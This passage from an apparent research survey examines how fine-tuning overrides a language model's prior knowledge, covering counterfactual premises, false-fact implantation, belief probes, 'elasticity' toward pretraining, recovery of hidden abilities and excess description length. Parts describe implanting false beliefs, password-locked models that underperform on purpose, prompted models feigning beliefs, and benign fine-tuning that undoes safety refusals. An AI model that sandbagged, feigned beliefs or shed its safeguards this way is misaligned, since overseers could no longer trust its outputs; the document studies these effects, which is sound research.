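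Fifty passes through thousands of examples is also a lot of training for an ability the model supposedly already had. The final accuracies don't show whether it needed all 50, but a researcher who judged only by the length of training might well have concluded that it taught the model something new.

### Rules that hold only when signalled

A swap of Python names applies only to code that follows the line that introduces it. A model has to learn this limit as well as the swap itself, but one trained only on swapped programs could learn to ignore that line and swap the names everywhere.

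A model can struggle with even a simple signal when there is little training data. In *RevOrder* (2024), a 7-billion-parameter model learned to solve maths problems with some of the numbers written backwards, but it had difficulty with the symbol for reversal, so the researchers put at-signs around every reversed number. In one example, the model solved an equation in reverse order but failed to turn the result the right way round.

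Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, studied a harder case, in which a premise changes one stored fact and leaves the others unchanged. To answer which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy, a model has to combine the new location of Paris with the stored fact that the tower is in Paris. If the premise instead moves New York to Canada, the answer should still be France.

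The first experiment tested production models on yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. When a premise added a new causal link, GPT-4o and GPT-5 were right 60% to 75% of the time, and fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 worked examples raised this to about 90%. When the premise contradicted common knowledge, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, and fine-tuning helped only slightly. The correct answers to some of these questions are debatable. In one example, the premise is that excessive rain makes deserts expand, and the model must decide whether excessive rain would therefore help cacti grow.

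#### Shortcuts in small networks

Yamin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts to rule out effects of the factuality training that production models receive. The networks learned to combine two stored facts to answer questions they hadn't seen. The researchers then fine-tuned them on similar questions with a counterfactual premise. The premise changed the first fact in a third of the questions, changed the second fact in another third, and was irrelevant in the rest.

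The networks soon learned to repeat whatever name the premise introduced, which is always correct when the premise changes the second fact, as in the example about Paris and Italy. With more training, accuracy on those questions fell. The networks never did well on questions with an irrelevant premise, even though these made up a third of the training examples.

When Yamin and colleagues instead fine-tuned the networks to write out the intermediate steps, with no premise contradicting what the networks had stored, accuracy reached 100%. Forgetting caused by fine-tuning in general therefore doesn't explain the failure. The small networks could also learn the selective rule when the researchers mixed the counterfactual examples into pretraining. Accuracy then approached 100% even on the worst of the three kinds of question, and it rose faster if a special token marked the counterfactual examples.

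The networks that saw the examples during pretraining also kept training on the original facts while they learned to override them, so the comparison doesn't show whether the timing itself mattered. Fine-tuning on a mixture of counterfactual questions and original facts would help separate the two explanations.

#### Why knowing when is harder

When a rule always applies, every training example pushes the model toward the same change. If "+" always includes an extra 3, for instance, the model can add it every time. A conditional rule can require different answers to the same question. If the correct location of the Eiffel Tower is Italy after one premise and France after another, the model can't fit both examples by making one answer more likely regardless of the premise.

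The model needs to test whether the premise is relevant. In this example, it must recall that the tower is in Paris, check whether the premise is about Paris, and use that result to choose between the premise and its stored knowledge. The small networks had not been trained to do this, because none of their original training questions came with a premise.

A model that can't tell whether a premise is relevant might learn the shortcut of always giving the altered answer. Suppose it can produce both the altered answer and the stored one, and two-thirds of the premises are relevant. Always giving the altered answer is then correct for every relevant premise and wrong for every irrelevant one, so overall accuracy is 67%. The model minimises its loss by giving the altered answer a probability of 2/3 in every case, which leaves an average loss of 0.64. At that point, the gradients from the two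 kinds of example cancel out, and the model can reduce its loss further only by learning to detect relevance.

The small networks relied too much on the premise, while the production models mostly had trouble when it contradicted what they had learned. An average over all questions could hide either problem, so researchers need to report accuracy separately for cases where the rule applies and cases where it doesn't.

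The small networks' failure does point to a missing ability. They learned to give the contradictory answer almost at once, so what they lacked was the ability to test for relevance.

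## Measuring how much of the old belief remains

A model that has learned a contradictory answer may still favor the old one when a question takes another form. Suppose researchers have trained a model to answer that cakes bake at 450°F, although most recipes it saw in pretraining gave 350°F. They can look for the old answer in six ways:

| Measurement | Example | Sign that the old answer survives |
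|---|---|---|
| Open answers | Ask how hot the oven should be | The model answers 350°F |
| Multiple-choice probabilities | Offer 350°F and 450°F as options | 350°F gets the higher probability |
| Linear probes | Classify the model's activations for each statement as true or false | The probe rates the 350°F statement as truer |
| Questions several inferences away | Ask for a bakery's oven maintenance budget | The estimate assumes ordinary temperatures |
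| Direct challenge | Argue with the model, or warn it that its training contained a falsehood | The model goes back to 350°F |
| Further training | Fine-tune on unrelated text and ask again | 350°F returns |

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used this false fact and 23 others to measure "belief depth", or how closely an implanted fact resembles one learned in pretraining. "Belief" here is shorthand for patterns in a model's answers and activations.

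### Open answers and multiple-choice probabilities

Open answers show what a user would see, but researchers also need to vary the question format, because a model may give the new answer only to questions that resemble its training data. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) continued the pretraining of several models on text containing false answers to general-knowledge questions, for example that hockey players hit a ball rather than a puck. It used ten question formats, including an incomplete sentence, a yes-or-no question and a request for a single word. The models gave the false answer 21% to 28% of the time when 10% of the training examples were false, and 79% to 91% of the time when 90% or more were false, so some old answers survived even then.

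A model's open-ended answer doesn't show how narrowly the new answer beat the old one. Churina and colleagues also measured the log-odds of the old, true answer against the new, false one. The false answer is more likely at both −0.2 and −8, but at −0.2 the true answer still has 45% of the probability that the two share.

Multiple-choice questions put the old answer in front of the model, so they can reveal a preference that open answers hide. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found such a case when they fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to arithmetic word problems, trivia, and questions about cooking and the rules of sports. The model wrote the wrong answers itself, then rewrote them three times to make them worse. Another model rated how wrong each answer was, and the researchers divided the answers into five levels. In one example, from a smaller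 model, the mildest wrong answer placed the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and the most extreme had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

After training, the model's open-ended answers to new questions were about as wrong as the answers it had trained on. But when the researchers had it choose among the true answer and one wrong answer from each level, it still favored the true answer. They rotated the letters so that a preference for "A" or "B" would not affect the result.

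The training answers followed no common rule except being wrong to a certain degree. A model can't learn from such data which wrong answer is expected for a new question, but it can learn to avoid the right one. General knowledge scores also stayed close to the original model's, apart from a modest drop after some of the trivia training. The model therefore seems to have learned a way of answering while keeping most of what it knew.

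The disagreement could also come from the format. The training data contained only open answers, so the change may not have carried over to multiple-choice questions. Researchers could check by using the same open format to teach a model an invented fact, which has no old answer to compete with. If the model then failed to choose that fact in a multiple-choice test, a similar failure on a contradicted fact wouldn't be evidence that the old belief remained.

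### Linear probes

A linear probe can detect information that a model doesn't express in its answers, but it may also pick up something other than a lasting belief. In the experiment with graded wrong answers, the probe and the multiple-choice test gave conflicting results. As the training answers became more wrong, the probe became worse at separating answers of that kind from true ones, while the multiple-choice probabilities still favored the truth.

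Slocum and colleagues found a clearer case of probes wrongly indicating that a model's belief had been replaced. They trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to implanted facts. For most kinds of fact, the probes classified the false version as true and the original as false. This happened both in models fine-tuned on the false fact and in models that were only given it in the prompt. The prompted models' weights had not changed, and those models often abandoned the false fact when challenged. A probe can therefore detect a claim that the model treats as true only during one conversation.

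In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one model. The test also included 20 ordinary facts that they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all the false events dated after the model's pretraining data ended and three of the five dated shortly before.

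Even a successful probe of this kind doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the fine-tuned claims. The generated training documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web text, and Slocum and colleagues suspect the probe partly relied on this difference.

Fine-tuning can also change how a model represents truth in general. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports the gap between a probe's average ratings of plain truths and plain falsehoods in Llama 3 8B. The gap fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on one of three false facts, and to 0.75 after training on mathematical solutions. When a probe's rating of one fact falls, researchers should therefore check whether its ratings of unrelated facts fell too.

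### The same false fact, taught in two ways

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also used a probe to measure how much belief survived when they changed a single fact. They chose 12 facts that the original Qwen model clearly represented as true, including the result of the Brexit referendum, and trained a separate model on a false version of each. All the models then asserted the false version in their open answers. The researchers calculated the surviving belief as

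surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts.

A positive value means that the probe still scores the true version higher than the false one, and a negative value means the reverse.

Models that kept more of the old belief also gave more misaligned answers, meaning harmful or otherwise troubling responses to unrelated questions. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. The higher figure apparently leaves out Pluto, the one fact whose model was more misaligned than its remaining belief predicted. With only 12 facts, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.35 to 0.93.

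In the experiment with graded wrong answers, the share of misaligned responses rose from 4% to more than 60% as the arithmetic answers became more wrong. Content filters flagged almost none of the single-fact training data, and someone updating a model's knowledge would not have found the problem by checking that the model states the new fact. The correlation doesn't prove that surviving belief causes misalignment, but the probe did measure a difference that didn't appear in the models' answers about the fact.

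How much of the old belief remained also depended on how the researchers produced the training answers. For one dataset, they told the model writing the answers to rely on a false claim and never admit that it was false. For the other, they gave it a coherent account of a world in which the claim was true. They removed these prompts before fine-tuning, so both datasets contained only questions and answers.

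Training on answers written from the coherent account usually brought the measured surviving belief below zero. Answers written under the instruction to assert the claim left more of the old belief in place and produced more misalignment on 11 of the 12 facts. Both datasets taught the same false claim to copies of the same model, so how new the claim was to the model can't explain the difference in reversion.

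### Questions several inferences away

If a model has thoroughly absorbed a fact, the fact should affect its answers to questions that don't mention it. To implant a false claim this thoroughly, Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that treated the claim as true, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then asked the model for estimates and practical help that depended indirectly on the claim. For instance, a model trained on the false baking temperature had to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out.

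The trained models usually reasoned from the false fact unless it was blatantly false. Models trained on many paraphrases of a single description did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on questions only distantly related to the fact. Asking only direct questions would not have revealed this difference.

The new belief doesn't always spread to related ones. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports experiments on smaller models using false baking instructions. In a 3-billion-parameter model, a probe's rating of the instructions rose by 0.53, and its ratings of related statements rose by 0.27. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the rating of the instructions rose by 0.38, but the ratings of related statements fell by 0.02.

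A distant question can also miss the new belief because the model can't make the inference. To rule this out, researchers can ask equally distant questions about an ordinary fact. The scoring can hide uncertainty too. Slocum and colleagues left out answers that didn't clearly fit either version, so a model that became vague about the subject could score the same as one that remained sure.

Distant questions don't reliably detect pretence either, because the prompted models in the same study also reasoned from the false fact when estimating quantities and doing practical tasks.

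### Direct challenge

Challenging the models distinguished fine-tuned models from prompted ones better. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked models to find errors in a text that asserted the false fact, and had another model argue against the false fact for four turns. Prompted models often stopped asserting it, while models trained on documents mostly continued to.

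The result could still depend on what the model was asked to do. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticize a text about it. Longer reasoning made much less difference. When Qwen3-32B reasoned at length, it switched between the implanted fact and the original one in at most 10% of cases.

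A model can pass some tests for a false belief by pretending to hold it. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* prompted Llama 3.3 70B to pretend that honey spoils quickly. The model scored 100% on two multiple-choice tests and two tests with written answers. It still scored almost 100% when the prompt also stated the true fact or warned the model that it had been fine-tuned on something false.

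Slocum and colleagues gave their models a similar instruction to pretend. These models also did well on direct questions, but poorly when told to scrutinize their reasoning. The two results may differ because the facts or the wording of the challenges differed. At the least, one warning in the prompt isn't enough to rule out pretence.

When challenged, a model might abandon an implanted fact because the old belief remains, or because it tends to agree with users even about facts it has learned thoroughly. To separate the two, researchers should challenge it in the same way on ordinary true facts, and count reversion only to the extent that it abandons the implanted fact more often than those.

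*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) found that challenging a model can expose a weakness that its activations don't reveal. Qwen3-8B was trained on documents about thousands of false facts, each starting with its fact in a tag, so that the model would accept any new fact placed in the tag. After training on 10,000 facts, the model acted on unseen facts without mentioning the tag in 86% of its answers to simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model.

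Sutradhar and Roger then looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in a translation of the model's middle-layer activations. These words appeared about as rarely as in a model fine-tuned on that one fact. But the model gave in more often when a user said that authoritative sources disagreed. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to reward answers that followed the fact without citing the tag. This raised some scores, but they warn that training against a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust.

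### Implausible facts leave more of the old belief

The less plausible a fact was to the original model, the less completely Slocum and colleagues could implant it. Before training, they measured the log-probability that the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. On most tests, this measure accounted for about 60% of the variation in how completely facts were implanted (r² of about 0.6). The model's own ratings of plausibility on a ten-point scale were a weaker predictor.

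Implausible facts also needed more training. The models generally began to adopt false facts after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens, but training on more documents continued to strengthen belief in blatantly false ones. The variety of documents also mattered for these facts. For one of them, cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000, while keeping the amount of training the same, lowered agreement with the false fact in open answers from 80% to 50%.

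*What happens when you train models on false facts* seems to suggest the opposite. Among statements related to an implanted fact, those that a probe had rated close to 0 or 1 shifted the most, and the post concludes that strong priors don't protect beliefs. But a large shift can still leave a belief weak. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the rating of the false baking instructions rose by 0.38 but reached only 0.47, while the rating of a false claim about a new dwarf planet rose by just 0.09, from 0.85 to 0.94.

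The gravity example shows why this limit is weak evidence about new abilities. A model that can calculate with an inverse square law can usually calculate with an inverse cube law, since only the exponent changes. The false law is hard to implant because it conflicts with so much else the model has learned, and it would still be hard to implant if the model could already use it perfectly.

### Further training and the claim of elasticity

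An old answer that no longer appears in any test may still return when researchers train the model on something else. They need to check that the new data don't contain that answer. Ordinary web text, for instance, includes many cake recipes and could teach the model the usual temperature again. A comparison model that never learned the old answer can help distinguish recovery from relearning. If both models are trained on the same data and only the one that had learned the old answer starts to answer 350°F, that answer probably survived the earlier fine-tuning.

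Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) claim in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models can return toward their original behavior because pretraining datasets are much larger than fine-tuning datasets. They call this tendency *elasticity* and divide it into resistance, in which a pretrained model tends to keep its original behavior, and rebound, in which a fine-tuned model moves back toward it. They focus mainly on alignment training, which teaches models to give safe and helpful answers.

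#### The compression argument

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. If the model gives a text a probability of p, an ideal code needs about −log₂ p bits to store it, so lowering the training loss also shortens the code. Ji and colleagues treat a trained model as a single code for all its datasets, each weighted in proportion to its size.

Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment dataset, and D₃ a still smaller dataset that researchers add later. As D₃ grows, the code fits both earlier datasets less well. Ji and colleagues derive that the fit to D₂ changes about

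k = |D₁| / |D₂|

times as fast as the fit to D₁. If the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times as large as the alignment dataset, a small addition should disturb the alignment behavior about 10,000 times as much. They compare this to two springs in a row. The same force stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one, and a larger dataset acts like a stiffer spring.

The argument applies to a model fitted to all the data at once, but developers train models in stages. During fine-tuning, the pretraining data no longer contribute to the loss, so the objective doesn't keep the model fitted to them unless developers add a term that does. Recent examples can therefore influence the model far out of proportion to their number. Gao and colleagues, for example, needed only 32 examples to make a model give mostly flipped answers. Ji and colleagues name their assumption about how the data are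 distributed as the main theoretical limitation.

#### The experiments on resistance and rebound

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models in three stages and saved a copy after each. They then trained earlier copies on the later copies' answers (forward) and later copies on the earlier copies' answers (backward). Training backward gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. A later copy has already been through the earlier stage, so it may predict the earlier answers more easily for that reason. The later answers may also be harder for any model to predict.

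The rebound tests used models trained first on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe replies. Models with more of the first training started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. Scores fell steeply at first and then more slowly. The initial fall was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

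Gradient descent can explain part of this pattern without a pull toward pretraining. It changes a model fastest when the model is confidently wrong, as in the earlier calculation for flipped labels, so a model with more positive training should fall quickly at first and then slow down. This doesn't explain why that model ended lower than the others. But the second dataset was the opposite of the first rather than neutral, so the models could have been learning the new behavior instead of returning to an old one.

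In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 harmless instruction-following examples. When the examples were chosen at random, this unrelated training partly undid the models' refusals. The success rate of attacks meant to elicit harmful answers rose from 2.1% to 12.7% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 3.2% to 9.8% in Llama 3.1 8B.

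When Bach and colleagues used the examples with the largest gradients, the attack success rate in the Qwen model reached 18.4%, compared with 5.8% for examples with moderate gradients. The large-gradient examples also left the model closer to its pretrained version and further from its aligned one.

This agrees with elasticity but doesn't establish the mechanism. Bach and colleagues also checked whether large gradients pointed back toward the pretrained weights, but they found only modest correlations (0.18 to 0.41) in parts of the final layer and called the support preliminary. Many of the large-gradient examples required short answers where the aligned model would have written long ones, so some of the movement may reflect a change of style. The theorem also depends on dataset sizes, and these three sets of examples were the same size.

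### Old abilities that return in a few steps

Studies of small artificial networks give more direct evidence that fine-tuning can hide an ability without removing it. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) studied transformers whose abilities they knew in advance. They compiled a program into the weights of some and trained others on text from an artificial grammar.

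In one task, Jain and colleagues took a network that could count how often a certain letter appeared in a string and fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In some of the training data, the new letter always appeared a fixed number of times more than the old one. The network could get those examples right by counting the old letter and adding a constant, just as a model can learn a + b + 3 by adding 3 to the usual sum. This method would fail only on strings without that fixed difference.

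Jain and colleagues call such an addition a *wrapper*, a small transformation on top of a mostly unchanged ability. They found that fine-tuning usually produced wrappers. Removing a few weights or neurons could restore the original behavior, and a linear probe could still recover the original answers.

They also trained the networks again on data from the original pretraining task, a method they call reverse fine-tuning. The networks began to use the old ability again after only a few steps. Some recovery was expected because these data contained the old task, but its speed suggests that the networks didn't have to relearn the ability. Similar experiments on language models trained on simple children's stories supported the same conclusion.

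How quickly an ability returns may also depend on how long the model was fine-tuned before testing, since Luo and colleagues' model recovered its French much less readily after long fine-tuning.

### Whether reversion is a sign of new learning

When a fine-tuned model reverts to its old answer, this shows that the old answer survived. It doesn't show that the new answer required a new ability, because answers elicited by a prompt alone can also revert. Slocum and colleagues instructed models to pretend that a false claim was true, without changing their weights. The models gave the false answer to direct questions but often returned to the true one when told to scrutinize it.

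A model can also show little sign of reversion because what it learned was new to it. Slocum and colleagues invented a researcher and a 2018 study for a false claim about financial markets. When they later asked the trained model to improve a trading algorithm, it cited the study, although the request didn't mention it. The model could not have learned about the study in pretraining. The false events dated after the end of pretraining were also new to the model, and they were the ones that the stricter probes couldn't distinguish from true facts. These events had few old answers to compete with, which would explain why the model learned them so well.

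Deliberately suppressed abilities leave the same trace as an overridden answer. For example, researchers create password-locked models by training them to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. If further training restores good performance, this shows that the original ability survived, but not that the model needed a new ability to perform badly.

The same reasoning applies to a model that has learned addition in base 9. If it returns to decimal sums in word problems, it has kept decimal addition and hasn't fully extended the new rule to them. Fine-tuning may still have taught it when to carry in base 9, or it may already have been able to do so. To find out which, researchers need to test the original model with the rule in its prompt.

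## Measuring how much slower the learning is

Two copies of a model can learn equally fast by one measure and at very different speeds by another. Suppose one copy trains on flipped labels and the other on arbitrary labels, and both begin to answer correctly after 20 examples. The contradiction caused no delay as measured by the number of examples. But if the flipped label started with a probability of 2% and the arbitrary one with 50%, the first copy's total loss on those 20 examples was more than five times the second's. Researchers' choices of learning rate, batch size and answer format can each also make a slowdown appear or disappear.

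### Steps, examples and the area under the curve

The simplest measure is the number of training steps a model needs to reach a chosen accuracy. This number depends on the batch size, and a model can take many steps on very little data. Cai and colleagues, for example, trained a model on a single sum. The number of distinct examples is a better guide to how much data the model needed. Measuring it takes more compute, because each dataset size needs a separate run when the model makes several passes over the data.

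Some targets never reach the chosen level. In Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's study of medical codes, the model had not learned 28% of the codes after 20 epochs. Averaging over only the learned codes would have made the task look easier than it was, so the researchers used survival analysis, which treats an unlearned code as one that would take longer than 20 epochs. On average over the training period, the model acquired codes it had shown signs of knowing at about 2.6 times the rate of the others.

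That ratio changed as training went on. The model learned the partly known codes fastest in the second epoch and had stopped learning them by the tenth, but it was still learning the others in the twentieth. Among the partly known codes, it took an average of 1.0 epochs to learn those it had produced in at least 10% of samples before training, and 3.4 epochs to learn those it had produced less often. A code could therefore be slower to learn even when the model already had some access to it.

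Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, show several measures on one graph of loss on new data against the number of training examples. Researchers can use it to find the loss at a given number of examples, the number of examples needed to reach a given loss, or the area under the curve. The choice can reverse a ranking. Whitney and colleagues trained small classifiers to recognise handwritten digits from different kinds of features. With 60 examples, features from a network trained to compress and reconstruct the digits gave a loss of 0.70, better than the 0.88 from a network trained on photographs. With 31,936 examples, the features from the photograph network did better, with a loss of 0.05 compared with 0.13.

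Curves for flipped and arbitrary labels could cross in the same way. A model might start with a lower loss on "foo" and "bar" but improve faster on flipped "positive" and "negative", because it already uses those words to separate the classes. A comparison at one dataset size would not show the crossing.

The area under the curve can also show that one task was harder to learn than another when final accuracy does not. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) describes small classifiers trained to predict, from a language model's activations, either words' real parts of speech or, as a control, arbitrary tags. On the lowest layer, accuracy was slightly higher for the control (96.3%) than for the real labels (93.7%), but the losses recorded during learning added up to 302 kilobits for the control and 173 for the real labels. On the next layer, the totals were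 515 kilobits for the control and 96 for the real labels.

Time and area can give very different estimates of how much the same prior slows learning. In the one-parameter calculation for flipped labels, a model that started with log-odds of 4 for the old label took 1.09 times as long to reach 98.2% confidence as a model with no preference. The total loss above its final level, added up along the same two paths, was 13.4 with the prior and 3.4 without it, a ratio of about 4. The ratios differ because the model spends little of its training time undoing the prior, but its loss is highest during that time.

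### How to calculate excess description length

Excess description length (EDL) is an area of this kind. Donoway and colleagues define it through a procedure that needs only ordinary training records and a test set:

1. Before the model trains on an example, record its loss on the correct answer in bits, −log₂ p.
2. Train on that example and go on to the next, until the model has seen all n examples once. Add up the recorded losses.
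3. Train for more passes if they help, but don't add their losses to the total.
4. Measure the finished model's average loss on held-out examples, multiply it by n, and subtract the result.

In symbols, if θᵢ₋₁ is the model just before it trains on example i, and θ* is the finished model,

EDL = Σ loss(θᵢ₋₁, example i) − n × test loss(θ*).

The sum in the second step is the length of the message a sender would use to transmit the labels to a receiver who has only the inputs. Both hold identical copies of the model and agree on how to train it. The sender can transmit each label in about −log₂ p bits, and both then train on it, which keeps their copies identical. After the last label, the receiver has the finished model without having received its weights. Sending n new labels with that model would still take n × test loss bits. EDL is the length of the original message minus this amount,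 and it measures the part of the message that training has turned into better predictions.

Whitney and colleagues earlier proposed surplus description length, which adds up only the loss above a level the researcher chooses in advance. It assumes there is enough data for the model to reach that level. EDL works with any amount of data because it uses the loss the model achieved.

### What the prior adds to EDL

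A hypothetical example shows how much of EDL can come from contradiction. A model trains on 200 reviews with flipped labels and learns the rule after 20 of them. It assigns the target label a probability of 2% on each of the first 20, so the loss on each is −log₂ 0.02, or 5.64 bits. The loss on each of the other 180 is 0.1 bits, and the final test loss is also 0.1. The total training loss is 113 + 18 = 131 bits, and subtracting 200 × 0.1 leaves an EDL of about 111 bits.

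With perfectly neutral labels, each of the first 20 examples costs 1 bit and everything else is the same:

| Training run | Loss on each of the first 20 | Loss on each of the other 180 | Final test loss | Sum of losses | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default labels | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 6 | 0 |
| Neutral labels | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 38 | 18 |
| Flipped labels | 5.64 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 131 | 111 |
| Flipped labels, never learned | 5.64 | 5.64 | 5.64 | 1,129 | 0 |

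The rule is equally simple with neutral and flipped labels, and the model finds it after the same number of examples. The extra 93 bits come entirely from the model's confidence in the old answer. EDL on a contradictory target therefore measures both undoing the prior and learning the rule. Both fit the definition, since both improve the model's predictions on new flipped examples. But it would be a mistake to read all 111 bits as new ability, because most of them come from undoing the prior.

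The run that never learned also has an EDL of zero, because its test loss is as high as its training loss. EDL means little unless researchers report the final test loss beside it. Surplus description length handles this failure better, because with the target level set at 0.1 bits it would be "more than 1,109 bits", a lower bound that shows the model hadn't reached the target.

### Signatures of elicitation and teaching

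Donoway and colleagues distinguish elicitation from teaching mainly by how EDL *per example* changes as the dataset grows. In elicitation, EDL per example falls from the start, because the first few examples show the model which ability to use and later ones add little. It can rise before it falls in teaching.

They explain the rise with a model of a task that has K separate parts. Each example teaches one part, chosen at random, and lowers the loss on that part by Δ bits. The expected EDL per example is then

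(KΔ/n) × [1 − (1 + n/K)e^(−n/K)].

For a task with 100 parts, this is 0.18Δ after 50 examples, peaks at about 0.30Δ after 179, and falls to 0.10Δ after 1,000. When the model has learned few parts, its final test loss is still high, so subtracting that loss removes most of the total. Once it has learned nearly all of them, further examples mostly repeat what it has learned.

A contradicted prior can produce the same rise and fall in EDL per example. After a single pass through ten reviews, the model with flipped labels hasn't switched yet, so its test loss is still 5.64 bits and its EDL is zero. EDL per example is 5.5 bits with 20 reviews, 0.55 with 200, and 0.055 with 2,000. It also rises in the neutral run, to 0.9 bits at 20 examples, because that model too improves only after a delay. So a rise shows that early examples didn't help much by themselves, not that the model lacked the ability.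 An experiment whose smallest dataset had 100 reviews would have missed the rise.

The experiments behind these two signatures appear in a companion paper, *Bits That Count*. Donoway and colleagues summarise its results, in which both signatures held on arithmetic and reasoning tasks across Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model. *Bits That Count* also covers reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. In many cases of elicitation, a few bits from a single example brought out a large share of a model's maximum performance.

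#### Teaching the skill beforehand

The strongest evidence that EDL tracks missing abilities comes from an intervention. The researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator, and then measured how much information it needed to learn a target task that used the skill. After this training, the target task required eliciting the skill rather than teaching it, and the information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Because the researchers changed what the model knew beforehand, the result supports a causal link between missing abilities and EDL, which a comparison of unrelated tasks could not do.

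A tenfold difference in EDL doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks an ability. In the invented case, flipping the labels raised EDL about sixfold, from 18 to 111 bits. If the flipped label had started with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the loss on each early example would have been 13.3 bits. EDL would then have been 264 bits, nearly 15 times the neutral figure, even though the model would still have had only one swap to learn.

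#### Limits of a small adapter

Donoway and colleagues also report that fine-tuning with adapters falls behind full fine-tuning once EDL per trainable parameter passes a threshold, which is about 0.01 to 0.1 bits in elicitation and more than 1 bit in teaching. (*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* looks for a similar distinction by counting trained parameters.) A small adapter can therefore slow learning for reasons unrelated to the prior, and researchers who use one should repeat at least one run with a much larger adapter.

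The model's prior preference for "positive" complicates this signature too. With 1,000 trainable parameters, 18 bits is 0.018 bits per parameter and 111 bits is 0.11, which is just above the range reported for elicitation. But undoing the preference needn't take much storage, because one parameter that lowers the log-odds of "positive" could remove it for every review.

### Why random labels can score above zero

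Random labels should give an EDL of about zero, since they contain nothing the model can apply to new examples. Donoway and colleagues prove this for an idealised learner, and in their experiments EDL fell close to zero when they shuffled the labels. The control matters because a model can take many training steps to memorise random labels, and anyone measuring learning by training steps would count that memorisation as learning.

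The proof assumes that the model starts out giving all the labels roughly equal probability, which isn't true of a model with a strong prior. Suppose that half the random labels agree with the model's preferred answer, with a loss of 0.03 bits each, and half contradict it, with a loss of 5.64 bits each. The average loss is 2.84 bits, compared with 1 bit for a model that gives both labels 50%. If the model learns to stop being confident after 20 examples, its EDL is about 37 bits, even though no rule relates the labels to the reviews.

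*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports this effect when training on random sequences. Before training, Qwen2.5-0.5B needed an average of 1,068 bits to encode such a sequence, well above the paper's baseline of 704. Training on a large set of them reduced this to about 840 bits for unseen random sequences. The adapter had learned only what random tokens look like overall, and by the paper's measure it hadn't memorised any training sequence.

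A random-label run on a task with a strong prior therefore shows how much EDL comes from the model losing its confidence. Researchers should measure this amount rather than assume it is zero. They should also stop training before memorisation makes the model confidently wrong on new examples, because that would raise the final test loss and could push EDL below zero.

### Learning rate and batch size

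A low learning rate can inflate EDL without changing the finished model. Suppose the model in the invented case trains on the flipped labels at a rate so low that its loss stays at 5.64 bits per example throughout the first pass, and it reaches a test loss of 0.1 only after several more passes. Its EDL is then 200 × 5.54, or about 1,109 bits, ten times what it was before.

Larger batches raise EDL because it counts the loss on a whole batch before the model updates. With 64 reviews per batch, EDL for the flipped labels is at least 64 × 5.54, or 355 bits, even if the model learns the swap in one update. With eight per batch, the minimum is 44 bits. A warm-up period, in which the learning rate rises from near zero, also raises EDL by prolonging the part of training when the loss is highest. Ten more examples before the model switches to the new labels would add 55 bits with flipped labels but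 only 9 with neutral ones. Small batches and a short warm-up keep these artificial increases small.

Donoway and colleagues advise holding the training algorithm fixed when comparing EDL across settings, or varying it deliberately. Research on low-rank adapters (LoRA) shows why researchers should vary the learning rate. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compared the standard method with nine variants that earlier papers had presented as improvements. The best learning rates for some methods differed by a factor of ten, but when each method used its best rate, their final results were all within 1 to 2% of one another. Of the 64 earlier papers Lee and colleagues examined, 46 had used a single fixed rate.

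Runs can also differ in how much a poor learning rate hurts them. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on classifying unsafe prompts. Both did best at a quarter of the rate that the researchers had fixed in advance. The original rate lowered LoRA's accuracy by 3.4 percentage points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2, so it exaggerated the gap between them. The paper *subliminal learning happens at every rank* studied how models pick up traits from another model's number sequences. It reports that a supposed peak at medium adapter sizes disappeared when each size had its own learning rate.

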